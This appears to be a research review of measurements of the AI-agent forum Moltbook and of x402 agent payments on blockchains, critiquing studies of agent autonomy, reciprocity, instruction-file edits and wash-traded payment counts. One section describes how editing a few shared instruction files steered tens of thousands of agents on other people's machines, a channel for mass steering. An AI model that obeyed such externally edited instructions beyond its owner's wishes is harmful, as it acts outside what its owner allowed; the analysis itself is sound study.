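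The main remaining check was a shutdown. After the Wiz discovery, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were running the irregular agents and came back first. Elsewhere in the same paper, Li claims that the heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners re-engaged, and cites an autonomous share of 47.9% for 3 to 6 February as support. The shutdown is a weak test if either order of return can confirm the method. The reset also meant that a person had to reconnect each agent, so the order of return may only reflect which owners were paying attention.

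Li's dates are also inconsistent. The start and end times in the methods section, 31 January and 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere the paper gives a start on 1 February, which would fit the 44 hours. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warned that errors might remain. This one matters because the comparison of posts before and after the breach uses the earlier date.

Li's best-known result concerns six phenomena that made Moltbook famous: talk of consciousness, the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism, anti-human manifestos, coin promotion, secret languages and the phrase "my human". Li found the earliest post matching keywords for each one, then checked the timing of its author's posts. None of the six started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributed four to people and one, "my human", to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions, but reached no conclusion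 about secret languages.

Only four of the six originators had a timing score. Since 84.7% of classified agents fell outside the autonomous band, four picked at random would all fall outside it about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so chance could easily explain the result. The keyword search was also crude. The first post it matched for "consciousness" discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

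Li also cited the fact that most of the themes became much rarer after the restart. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which Li attributed to owners who had stopped prompting. But the second-largest fall was in "my human", the phrase Li traced to the platform's instructions, so a sharp fall does not by itself show that humans had prompted a theme. Fading news coverage could also have caused the falls.

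The general conclusion that people drove the famous stories is probably still correct. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist, and this evidence doesn't depend on timing. The percentages are much less certain. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that it is difficult to tell an agent's own decisions from its user's prompting using public traces alone.

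Asking the owners helps more. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. All 11 had given their agents guidance or source material, in varying amounts. Owners of agents with unusually varied output tended to supply broad material and revise it when the agent became repetitive. An agent can keep strictly to its timer while working from material its owner changed last week, a case that fits neither of Li's two classes.

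### Conversation, communities and links

Zerhoudi's team collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over the 40 days up to 9 March. Nearly 60% of the posts received no comments. When a post did receive comments, the first typically arrived within a minute. In 91.4% of these threads the post's author never returned to comment, and in 85.6% no comment received a reply.

Estimates of reciprocity, the share of links that somebody returns, vary widely:

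| Study | Period | Links returned |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Li | First 14 days | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | First 40 days | 3.3% |

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers collected comments. A crawler that kept one link in ten at random would find about a tenth of the true reciprocity, because the return link for each link it kept would also have only a one-in-ten chance of being kept. Li had the text of only 11.6% of comments, though the selection wasn't random, and Zerhoudi's crawler missed some nested replies. The comparison with people is also inexact. Zerhoudi's benchmarks are 30–60% for online communities and 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure is for follows, not comments. Early Moltbook was nearly as reciprocal as Twitter by Holtz's figure.

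Di Ciocco's team made the fairest comparison, applying one method to both Moltbook and the Reddit of 2008. On Moltbook, it was more common for one user to comment on two others and for neither to respond, while Reddit had more mutual exchange. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise compares the site to a "broadcast-oriented forum or blog aggregator". The evidence that Moltbook had less mutual exchange is solid, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

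Zerhoudi's team recommends that designers of agent platforms track reciprocity instead of volume. Reciprocity is a sensible measure of whether a site is a society, but it is a poor guide to leverage, since a server that sends out software updates can break a million computers without any reciprocity.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents form real communities. An early study by Y.-Z. Lin and co-authors, which Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise, found that over 150,000 agents had sorted themselves into thematic communities without human help. Zerhoudi's team tested whether the communities' labels matched their contents and found that only 12 of the 863 with enough posts to test were focused, while m/travel, for example, had no posts about travel.

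Di Ciocco and colleagues reached an intermediate conclusion. They grouped communities that shared users and measured how similar the post titles within each group were. The average similarity was 0.43 on Moltbook, against 0.35 when they shuffled the communities at random. On Reddit it was 0.61 against 0.34. Moltbook therefore has some thematic order, but much less than a young human forum, and its communities' names matched their contents less closely as the six months went on.

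New words also spread among agents on Moltbook without their meanings settling much. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that more than 521 agents in over 80 communities used the word "crustafarian", regardless of who invented the religion it refers to. They also found that the contexts in which words appeared shifted nearly twice as much from week to week on Moltbook as on Reddit. They suggest that shared meaning doesn't build up because conversations on the site never change the underlying models. Counting the agents that use a new term would therefore overstate how much they had learned from each other.

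Links are more direct evidence of contact with the outside world. Zerhoudi's team extracted 971,325 links and reported that over 80% pointed to the platform's own infrastructure, while under 0.2% pointed to Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv combined. However, only 10% went to moltbook.com itself. The largest share, 48.4%, went to clawhub.ai, which the team counted as internal. ClawHub is the directory from which OpenClaw users install skills, so it lies outside the forum, and a skill installed from it can change what an agent does on its owner's computer. Much of this linking was probably spam, as four-fifths of all links were in comments and nearly all of those comments replied directly to a post. Still, the 80% figure, which makes Moltbook look most closed off, depends on counting ClawHub as part of the platform.

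### Edits to the instruction files

The most useful part of Zerhoudi's study concerns the files that Moltbook's agents download and follow. The team recovered 41 archived copies from between 30 January and 5 March, identified six changes and compared activity before and after each:

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
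| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle before posting, and looser rules on following | Posts rose 160%, and the spam rate rose from 8% to 16% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time had passed | Posts fell 48% |

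The wording of the files made a small difference to how agents voted. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. When the March checklist made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, though the data covered only four days after the change.

Each rule change applied to every agent at once, so there was no comparison group, and the site was already growing or shrinking for other reasons. The February crypto ban came just after a record burst of posting, some of which would have subsided anyway. Two rules changed together on 25 February, which makes their effects hard to separate. The caps on new agents may show very little about whether agents obey rules, because if the server rejects the twenty-first comment, the data are the same whether or not the agent has read the rule.

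Even so, this is the best evidence so far that the channel Willison worried about in January works. Whoever edits a few text files can apparently shift the behaviour of tens of thousands of agents on other people's machines within days, and Meta has controlled those files since March. Zerhoudi's team measured effects only on Moltbook itself. It is unknown whether agents would comply as readily with instructions to act elsewhere, and their owners' settings might block such actions.

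Edits to the instruction files also make every activity count harder to interpret. Posts rose 160% in one week and fell 48% in another, around edits unrelated to the site's importance. To interpret such swings, an observer needs an archive of the instruction files as well as the activity data.

### Moltbook by autumn 2026

By 31 July, when published counts stop, Moltbook held 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, according to Di Ciocco's team. Weekly activity peaked in the second week. Comments later levelled off, while posts continued to decline. Reddit, by contrast, grew throughout the matching six months of 2008. Tens of thousands of Moltbook accounts lasted less than two weeks, and only hundreds lasted three months or more.

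Comparing two crawls gives a rough estimate of the pace of posting over the summer. Lai and colleagues had collected 3.03 million posts from 181,585 agents by 15 June. The difference from Di Ciocco's totals is about 222,000 posts and 2,000 agents over 46 days, or about 4,800 posts a day, compared with 148,897 on the busiest day in February. The crawls may differ in coverage, so the estimate could be well off, but it agrees with the decline that Di Ciocco's team saw in their data.

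If that trend continued, Moltbook entered the autumn with steady commenting, few newcomers and declining posting. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, from November, still calls it a valuable testbed for open-ended interaction among agents. An observer who took the first week's registrations as a sign that Moltbook would become consequential within six months would now have to count that as a false alarm, unless Moltbook had a large effect elsewhere that crawls of the site could not detect.

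### Activity measures that might lead

Returning agents are the easiest to count. Owners pay model fees for every visit, so an owner who keeps an agent on the site for months may be getting something out of it. Lai's team set a reasonable standard, which about 17% of agents met. It required an account at least 15 days old, ten or more posts or comments, and no more than one gap of over a week. Zerhoudi's team used a much looser test and found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped. However, they counted any agent that was silent for the last two days of the data as stopped, which could include an agent that posts once a week.

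However, the heartbeat brings agents back by default, so a return may mean little, and faking returns takes at most a few model calls a day. The measure would also miss agents that read regularly without posting and agents that adopt a tool from a single post and never come back.

The operator of a site that Moltbook's agents link to could check its logs for agents that arrived and then did something there, such as opening an account, contributing code or placing an order. This would show more than a raw count of links, which is nearly worthless because of the spam. Even a count that excluded spam would miss influence that leaves no link, such as when an owner reads a post and acts on it. *The Moltbook Files* notes that agents' posts can also influence later models by ending up in their training data, because collections of web text routinely include social media posts without any check on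 who wrote them.

The adoption of tools outside the site comes closest to a real effect. An observer could pick skills that first appeared on Moltbook and count how many people with no Moltbook account were using them a month later. Comparing them with similar skills released elsewhere in the same week would help show whether Moltbook increased their use or they would have found users anyway. Zerhoudi's team counted links to ClawHub but not installations from it, so this evidence is still missing.

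Download counts would not be enough, because scripts can inflate them just as they can register agents. Continued use in public software projects would be harder to fake, since a maintainer with a reputation to protect has to accept the code. Private use inside companies and most harmful use would remain invisible. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook, but classifying posts cannot show whether anyone ran what was in them. Counting new tools would also miss edits to Moltbook's instruction files, which can change what agents do without a new installation.

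## Measurements of agent payments

Payments should be better evidence than posts, since a payment moves money. Completed x402 payments are also recorded on public blockchains, where anyone can look up the amount, the time and the two wallets. By October 2026, the published count of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, had passed 138 million. But the most thorough study so far found that about 85% of the payments it counted on Base stayed within groups of linked wallets. It could only narrow the amount that reached independent sellers to between $190,000 and $20 million.

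### An x402 payment, step by step

In 1997 the web's standards engineers reserved a reply code, 402 "Payment Required", for pages that cost money. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the code stayed unused because card fees made very small purchases uneconomic. Coinbase, the crypto exchange that developed Base, revived it with x402 in May 2025.

Suppose an agent wants the text of a web page, and a scraping service charges one cent for it.

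1. The agent sends the service an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the token it accepts. This is nearly always USDC, a dollar stablecoin.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent to that address. The agent then repeats its request with the signed message attached.
4. A facilitator checks the signature, sends the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas.
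5. One cent moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's, which completes the settlement, and the server returns the text.

The owner decides in advance to put money in the wallet, and no person approves the purchase itself. The facilitator only passes the payment on, because the signed message already fixes the amount and recipient.

Some of these purchases are clearly real. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine describes a scraping service that charges one cent per query and a contact database whose customers are sales teams with agents. Levine also bought the article's data over x402, for 47 cents in total. But the scraping service also accepts cards, so some of its x402 sales may replace card sales.

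### What the ledger records

An x402 settlement appears on the blockchain as a transfer of USDC, with a marker showing that the payer signed for it in advance. The blockchain does not record the request, the price quote or the delivered page. Bridges, exchanges and shops also use this signing method, EIP-3009. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats a count of such transfers as an upper bound on x402 payments.

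The ledger is even less useful for establishing who paid. It shows the same record whether an agent chose to buy a page, a script bought it on an hourly schedule, or the seller paid itself from a second wallet. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, points out that nothing in the protocol requires an agent.

Some data providers label these payments more confidently than the evidence allows. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely used blockchain database, classifies x402 settlements as business-to-business commerce with "high" confidence. That rule would count a wallet's payment to itself as trade between two businesses.

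Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted only signed transfers that a known x402 facilitator had relayed. They combined two lists of facilitators, which agreed on 29 of 30 names. Over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, this gave 136,708,672 settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million. Their other totals for the same period show how much depends on the counting rule:

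| What counts | Value on Base |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by an address that ever relayed a signed payment | $42.3 billion |
| Every signed transfer | $772 million |
| Signed transfers relayed by a known x402 facilitator | $44.1 million |
| Those that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue | $13.3 million |
| Those that reached such a service from a payer with no detected link to it | $187,861 |

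### The value-closure test

The usual methods for detecting wash trading flag identical amounts, machine-like timing and groups of wallets with one funder, but genuine agent activity can have all three features. An agent that calls a service at a fixed price pays the same amount thousands of times, day and night, and a company that hosts agents for its customers may fund all their wallets from one account.

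Ling and colleagues therefore relied on a different question: does the money ever reach anyone outside the payer's own group? They call this value closure. To test it, they traced three kinds of transfer: the payments themselves, the deposits that funded the paying wallets, and the "sweeps" that moved money out of the receiving wallets. They grouped wallets into a cluster if the wallets shared a funder that funded hardly anyone else, or if their addresses shared an improbable pattern of characters. Large exchanges did not count as a shared funder, since two strangers can withdraw money from the same exchange. Each payment then went into one of three tiers:

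| Tier | Meaning | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money circulates in a cluster that nothing leaves | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster found for the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other.

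The largest internal cluster belonged to an operator called lnpay. A funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31,551,433 payments, averaging about 1.3 cents, to a single receiving wallet, and none to an outside seller. The receiving wallet took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it, or 98.34%, back to the funder. The other $6,917 left the cluster, so the researchers classed the payments as internal, not fictitious. This loop made up 23% of all x402 payments on Base by count.

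The transfers could be innocent bookkeeping. The page that lnpay uses to advertise its service is titled "AIsa Payment Gateway". If AIsa's customers paid in advance by card, AIsa might use a loop like this to record each call a customer's agent made as one transfer. The blockchain data cannot rule this out, and the paper makes no claim about intent. Its summary describes the internal payments as operators paying themselves, which goes further than its definition, because a shared funder does not prove a shared owner. But even if the transfers are innocent, they would be a company's internal records, not sales to 31 million customers or even to 337.

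The evidence for some clusters is weaker than for lnpay's because only shared funding links their wallets. If all of these groupings were wrong, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%.

### How much value could be independent

The upper figure for independent trade is $20,258,746, which includes every payment the researchers could not prove fictitious. Excluding internal payments reduces it to $12.8 million. The lower figure, $187,861, covers only payments to services in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no detected link to them. Most of the gap between the upper and lower figures consists of payments to unidentified recipients, which might be private services or ordinary personal wallets.

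The lower figure may be too high, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, because some of those buyers may have links to the sellers that the method failed to find. The upper figure leaves out any x402 payments made through facilitators missing from their list. A model they trained on 438 wallets labelled by human judges classed 88% of the payers in the unattributed tier as behaving like manufactured traffic. They sensibly kept this result out of their estimates, since the judges may have assumed that anything machine-like was fake.

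### The shape and timing of the payments

The payments form a set of stars, each with many wallets paying one central recipient. The 20 largest stars carried 93% of all settlements. Reciprocity was 0.025, meaning that about 2.5% of the links between wallets had a payment going the other way. Low reciprocity is also normal in retail, where shops rarely buy from their customers.

The lack of shared customers is more telling. Among the 40 largest recipients, pairs shared an average of 0.36% of their combined payers, and the median pair shared none. In a working market for data and computing, some buyers would need more than one supplier.

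Timing is harder to interpret. Li took regular posting on Moltbook as a sign of an autonomous agent, but steady payments around the clock may point to a fleet of scripted wallets. Ling and colleagues measured how concentrated each wallet's payments were in one part of the day, with zero meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of listed services, 0.12 for wallets in internal clusters and 0.08 for fictitious payers. A randomly chosen customer of a listed service has a stronger daily rhythm than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85% of the time. But a fully autonomous agent would presumably work at night too, so the measure is better at finding people than at separating genuine agents from fake ones.

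Staying active for a long time does not show that a payer is a genuine customer either. Of the fictitious payers that were active for more than a week, 94% stayed active for more than four weeks, compared with 59% of customers of listed services. A script keeps running until somebody turns it off, even after real users would have tried the service and left.

### Campaigns and the cost of a payment

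The number of payments soared in late 2025 while the number of wallets making them collapsed:

| Month | Paying wallets on Base | Payments per wallet | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | about 4 million |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | about 12 million |

Most of the large jumps and falls in daily payments coincided with one operator starting or stopping. The self-paying wallets added almost two million payments a day when they started on 13 November. In June 2026 a single payer and recipient added about 395,000 a day. The launch of PING, a token people minted by making payments, caused one early surge. A major new version of the protocol, announced on 11 December 2025, had no visible effect.

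Operators could do this because a payment cost them almost nothing. From a sample of network fees, Ling and colleagues estimated that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $355,583 in gas, or a quarter of a cent each. A second sample, spread over more months, gave $142,996. The facilitators paid these fees. Operators also had a reason to raise the settlement count, a clear case of Goodhart's law, because public rankings listed services by their number of completed payments and some crypto tokens were marketed on the same number.

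The subsidy shrank on 1 January 2026, when Coinbase, which relayed 64% of the settlements, began charging a fee for each one. The daily count fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting fall in the series. The study could not separate the effect of the fee from that of several fleets shutting down within days of the change, so the fall does not show that the missing payments were made only because they were free.

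### How much of it comes from agents

Value closure tests whether a payment reached somebody else, but a simple script can make such a payment as well as an agent can. Hodge tried to separate agents from scripts, starting with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half the money.

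A permissive test then accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required this pattern to continue across months. In addition, the payer had to appear in the ERC-8004 registry or to have paid more than one seller. The tests put the agents' share at between 0.6% and 7.5%:

$25.62 million × 0.6% = about $0.15 million

$25.62 million × 7.5% = about $1.9 million

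This averages between $9,600 and $120,000 a month over about 16 months. Hodge separately reports that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which suggests that Hodge's figure is based on the strict test.

The estimates depend heavily on the rule about varying prices. Hodge assumed that a real agent tries different services, while a wallet that repeats one price is probably a script. But most x402 sellers charge a fixed price per call, and an agent with a single job may need only one seller. An agent that checked the same one-cent weather service 3,000 times a month would fail both tests. Hodge accepts that the rule may undercount such agents, so the permissive estimate of $1.9 million is not an upper limit. If these agents accounted for nine-tenths of what agents spend, the true total would be ten times as large, or $19 million.

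The rule can also err in the other direction. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by a blockchain data company, describes a wallet on Base that paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. Despite the varied prices, a single buyer paying a single recipient three times a second is very unlikely to be an agent choosing among sellers. Hodge's screens for bulk flows and for sellers with few buyers should exclude these payments. They might not exclude a loop like lnpay's, because a screen that counts addresses would count its 337 wallets as 337 buyers.

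### One month, three totals

Levine, an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, compared three estimates of agent payments over the same 30 days. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, citing x402's own website. Blockchain records from the data firm Allium showed about $3 million. Lucas Shin, an analyst at the data firm Artemis, excluded wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million.

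The last step, from $3 million to $1.6 million, is ordinary wash-trade filtering. Levine does not explain the much larger gap between the first two figures. A looser counting rule could easily produce it, since totals in the Base study ranged from $44 million to $42 billion depending on the rule used.

Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that operators cannot design around them. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that the filter marked an average of 64% of x402 payments as "gamed" between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026. It also found that 3.6 million payments passed the filter as real in the last two weeks of January, about 2.2 million of them on Polygon. When Four Pillars examined Polygon's payments directly, it counted 2.1 million and found that 30 new wallets had made 91.8% of them. Almost every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address.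 The wallets all started on 18 January and cut back sharply from 1 February. The two Polygon totals are so close that the filter must have accepted nearly all of this traffic.

The receiving address belonged to AIsa, the name on lnpay's payment page. AIsa charges agents per call for data from X and similar sites. Four Pillars could not tell whether the wallets were a large test of a real service or an attempt to inflate its numbers. The traffic later returned, and Bitquery found that the address received 5.7 million one-cent payments in August, worth about $57,000. AIsa's receipts from outside customers would show which explanation is right, but they are not on the blockchain.

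### Why the totals differ

The published totals cover different chains and periods and are filtered differently. OpenZeppelin (2026) quotes a total from the crypto firm Keyrock. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives another from Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with data from Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026, after filtering | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
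| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | All chains, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million |
| Bitquery | Five chains, August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

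Bitquery's figure is so large because it includes every signed USDC transfer, whether or not an x402 facilitator relayed it. One contract that moves money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the value. Bitquery classed 71% of the payments as agent payments, mainly because they were tiny, and two repeating relationships made up 83% of those. Excluding these two leaves about 2.2 million payments a month, which Bitquery considers the true size of agent commerce. If Bitquery's cut-off for a tiny payment is around one cent, the remaining payments are worth at most about $22,000 a month.

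Similar totals can also mislead when they come from different counting rules. Chainalysis counted 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September, close to the 136.7 million that Ling and colleagues counted up to 23 June. If both had used the same rule, Base would have carried fewer than two million payments in the three months between, but Bitquery counted 9.7 million on Base in August alone.

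Estimates differ most for Solana. Bitquery considered it the chain most like a real market, because no seller received more than 5.4% of the payments on the day it sampled. Ling and colleagues found that one recipient received 65% of Solana's settlements and that one funder had made the first deposit into 57% of the paying wallets. They counted only payments through known x402 facilitators, about 177,000 a day on average. Bitquery counted any payment of up to a cent for which someone other than the payer covered the network fee, and found 869,392 in a day. Solana has no marker for signed payments, and Bitquery warns that its rule also catches spam. Ling and colleagues' count is probably the better guide to x402, though it ended before Bitquery's began.

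The lowest estimates from three different methods are fairly close. They are about $20,000 a month for payments to listed services (from a total of $187,861), at most about $22,000 for Bitquery's remainder, and $5,000 to $11,000 for Hodge's agents. Each method probably misses genuine trade, since one counts only payments to sellers in a catalogue, another only tiny payments, and the third only payments with varying prices. Still, any claim that agents spend millions of dollars a month over x402 has to rely on payments whose purpose nobody has established.

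Most of these publishers also have something to sell. Coinbase developed both x402 and Base. Visa sells payment services for agents and paid for the research with Artemis. TRM Labs and Chainalysis sell blockchain monitoring, and Hodge's article concludes that the new market will need "agentic compliance". Bitquery's article ends by inviting readers to use its data service. Levine's firm invests in crypto companies, so the low figure of $1.6 million goes against its interest to some extent, although a venture investor can also benefit from describing a market as small now and large later. The Base study comes from university researchers who have no obvious stake and who published their rules.

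### Faster spending and repeat funding

Chainalysis drew the most optimistic conclusion. It published its report, *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, on 14 October 2026, according to *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The total number of payments on Base rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. Among the active wallets Chainalysis included, about 90% received a new deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% the year before. On this reading, developers have moved from one-off experiments to ongoing work. Eric Jardine, the firm's head of research, says future growth is "likely to be exponential".

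The rise in total payments is weak support for this, because a running total can never fall. In the Base study, 78% of all payments over the 280 days occurred in November and December 2025, when the number of paying wallets was shrinking.

The other two measures are more interesting because they describe what owners do with their money, but a fleet of linked wallets would produce the same pattern. Its operator has no reason to leave money idle, so each wallet starts paying soon after its first deposit, and the operator refills it when it runs low. In one cluster that Ling and colleagues examined, money returned to the central wallet 16 seconds after that wallet had funded a payer. If fleets replaced people trying out x402, the time to first payment would fall and repeat funding would rise, which are the changes Chainalysis found.

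The delay may also have been 73 days because many early users probably had a crypto wallet long before they tried x402, so the time since its first deposit would count as part of the delay. The fall to 18 minutes would then show that people now create wallets specifically for x402. That is a real change, but the wallets could equally be for agents, scripts or fleets.

Chainalysis could test its interpretation by excluding wallets that pay a seller who also sends money to the wallet's funder, then repeating the calculation. If 90% of the remaining wallets still received repeat funding, its case would be much stronger. For now, other data do not suggest exponential growth. Hodge found that the number of agents on x402 peaked in mid-2026 and then fell. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, which covers a separate Chainalysis analysis, reports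 that people already involved in crypto still dominated.

### Payment measures that could lead

The monthly value leaving the payer's cluster would be a far better measure than the number of payments. The data are public within seconds, and the total does not depend on how many small transfers make up a purchase. This second advantage will matter more as the new version of x402 spreads. According to Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, the new version lets a buyer pay once and then make further requests in the same session. Real use could therefore grow while the number of payments falls.

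Operators who know the clustering rule can evade it. An operator could fund each wallet separately from a large exchange, because the method deliberately doesn't treat large exchanges as shared funders. Two operators could also pay each other. If each sent the other $100,000, the method would count $200,000 in payments between clusters, even though neither operator had gained anything. Counting net flows would correct for these reciprocal payments, but detecting wallets that one operator funded through an exchange requires information that only the exchanges have.

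Repeat buying across unrelated sellers is a more promising signal, and could be measured by counting the clusters that pay at least three unrelated sellers in each of three consecutive months. Large recipients share almost no customers today, so a rise would stand out. The rise might also come early, because owners will probably let agents make small regular purchases from several suppliers before trusting them with large budgets.

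This measure needs a minimum monthly spend per buyer. At one cent per call, an operator could make 1,000 wallets look like loyal customers of three real sellers for $30 a month. If each buyer had to spend $100 a month, faking the same 1,000 customers would cost $100,000 a month, and the money would go to unrelated sellers. The measure would still miss agents that need only one supplier and buyers who use a payment router, an intermediary that passes money on to many sellers. Hodge found that much of the spending on AI services went through payment routers in mid-2026.

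Seller survival is a useful indicator only when staying active costs the seller something. Bitquery found that 4.6% of Base sellers with fewer than ten payments in July were still receiving payments in August, compared with 96.8% of those with 1,000 or more. The busy sellers may have found steady customers, but a loop like lnpay's would also keep receiving payments.

The end of a subsidy is a better test, because a genuine buyer will usually pay a small fee for something useful, while a fleet operator has to start paying for every fake sale. To use Coinbase's January 2026 fee as a test, an observer could take everyone who was paying through Coinbase in December 2025, follow them for six months, and compare them with the customers of facilitators that stayed free. A similar comparison will be possible whenever another facilitator starts to charge, as many may eventually have to, since Bitquery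 estimates that gas costs about a fifth of the value of a typical agent payment on Base.

A processor that runs a merchant checkout on Base already has paying customers. It collected $5.8 million in August and kept $59,295 in fees. The payments were around $35 each, which looks more like people shopping than agents buying data. The fees are also weaker evidence of paying customers if the processor and the merchants have the same owner, who would be paying themselves.

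## Data from agent marketplaces and registries

Payment records show how little money reaches independent sellers, but not whether selling to agents is worthwhile. Seller catalogues, agent registries and job boards provide some evidence on this, because they list who offers a service, at what price and with what ratings. Almost all of these records are nearly free to create, and the totals are much smaller if you count only sellers who have earned something.

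### Sellers in the x402 catalogue

Coinbase runs a catalogue where sellers can list services for agents to find and pay for over x402. Ling and colleagues matched its listings from June 2026 with payments on Base:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
| Distinct addresses receiving the money | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had received at least $10 | 249 |
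| Addresses that had received at least $100 | 97 |

Among the 624 addresses with any payment, the median had received $3.96 in its lifetime.

Duplication accounts for most of the drop from 25,163 to 811. Two sites that generate listings from templates produced 77% of the catalogue and earned about $2,234 from it. Three-quarters of the addresses had received a payment, but a single test payment from the seller's own wallet is enough to count. The larger receipts are also doubtful, because the top earners were mostly the centres of linked-wallet clusters. Some sellers may also earn money by card, which the blockchain would not show.

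Many of the listed services may not work. The researchers sent one simple request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, and 474 (52%) replied with a request for payment. Some of the others may have been working but expected a different kind of request.

The number of free agent listings depends mainly on how little it costs to generate them with software, because someone can post one without expecting any sales. A rise in shop leases, by contrast, may come before a rise in sales, because a shopkeeper who signs a lease presumably expects sales to cover the rent.

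AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money*, which tracks services for agents, counted 209,021 listings on 2 December 2026, up 16% from 179,468 on 26 November. Over the same six days, its count of the past week's payments fell 28%, while its estimate of monthly sales rose 27%. Six days is too short to establish a trend, and part of the rise in listings may only reflect listings the site imported from its sources.

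Estimated sales over 30 days were $74,931. The estimate multiplies each service's calls by its list price, and the calls come from the providers' own systems, so it does not measure payments received. One service accounted for about half of the total and the top three for about three-quarters. The other 96,053 services with any recorded use averaged 19 cents each.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted every paid address as a seller and found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers on Base in the 30 days before 3 August. The seller count is about a hundred times the number of payees in Coinbase's catalogue. Payments totalled $639,049, or about $7.58 per seller, including any circular payments.

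### ERC-8004's identity records

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. It has three parts. The identity registry gives each agent a token, which the owner can transfer, and a link to a file describing the agent and its services. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into operation on the three main chains by mid-May, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

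By 3 August, Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the ratings, while Base had about 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings.

Few of these identities list a service. In the earlier study of 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May, 3%, 4% and 15% respectively had a valid file that named at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents in all. The study established only that the files named these services, although its abstract calls them "live". The number that work is probably smaller, as it was in the x402 catalogue. Jin and colleagues found that 5.4% of identities published a service using MCP, a standard that lets agents call outside tools.

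Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that the first 10,000 agents were all registered within 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Liu could retrieve and read description files for only 72 of the agents.

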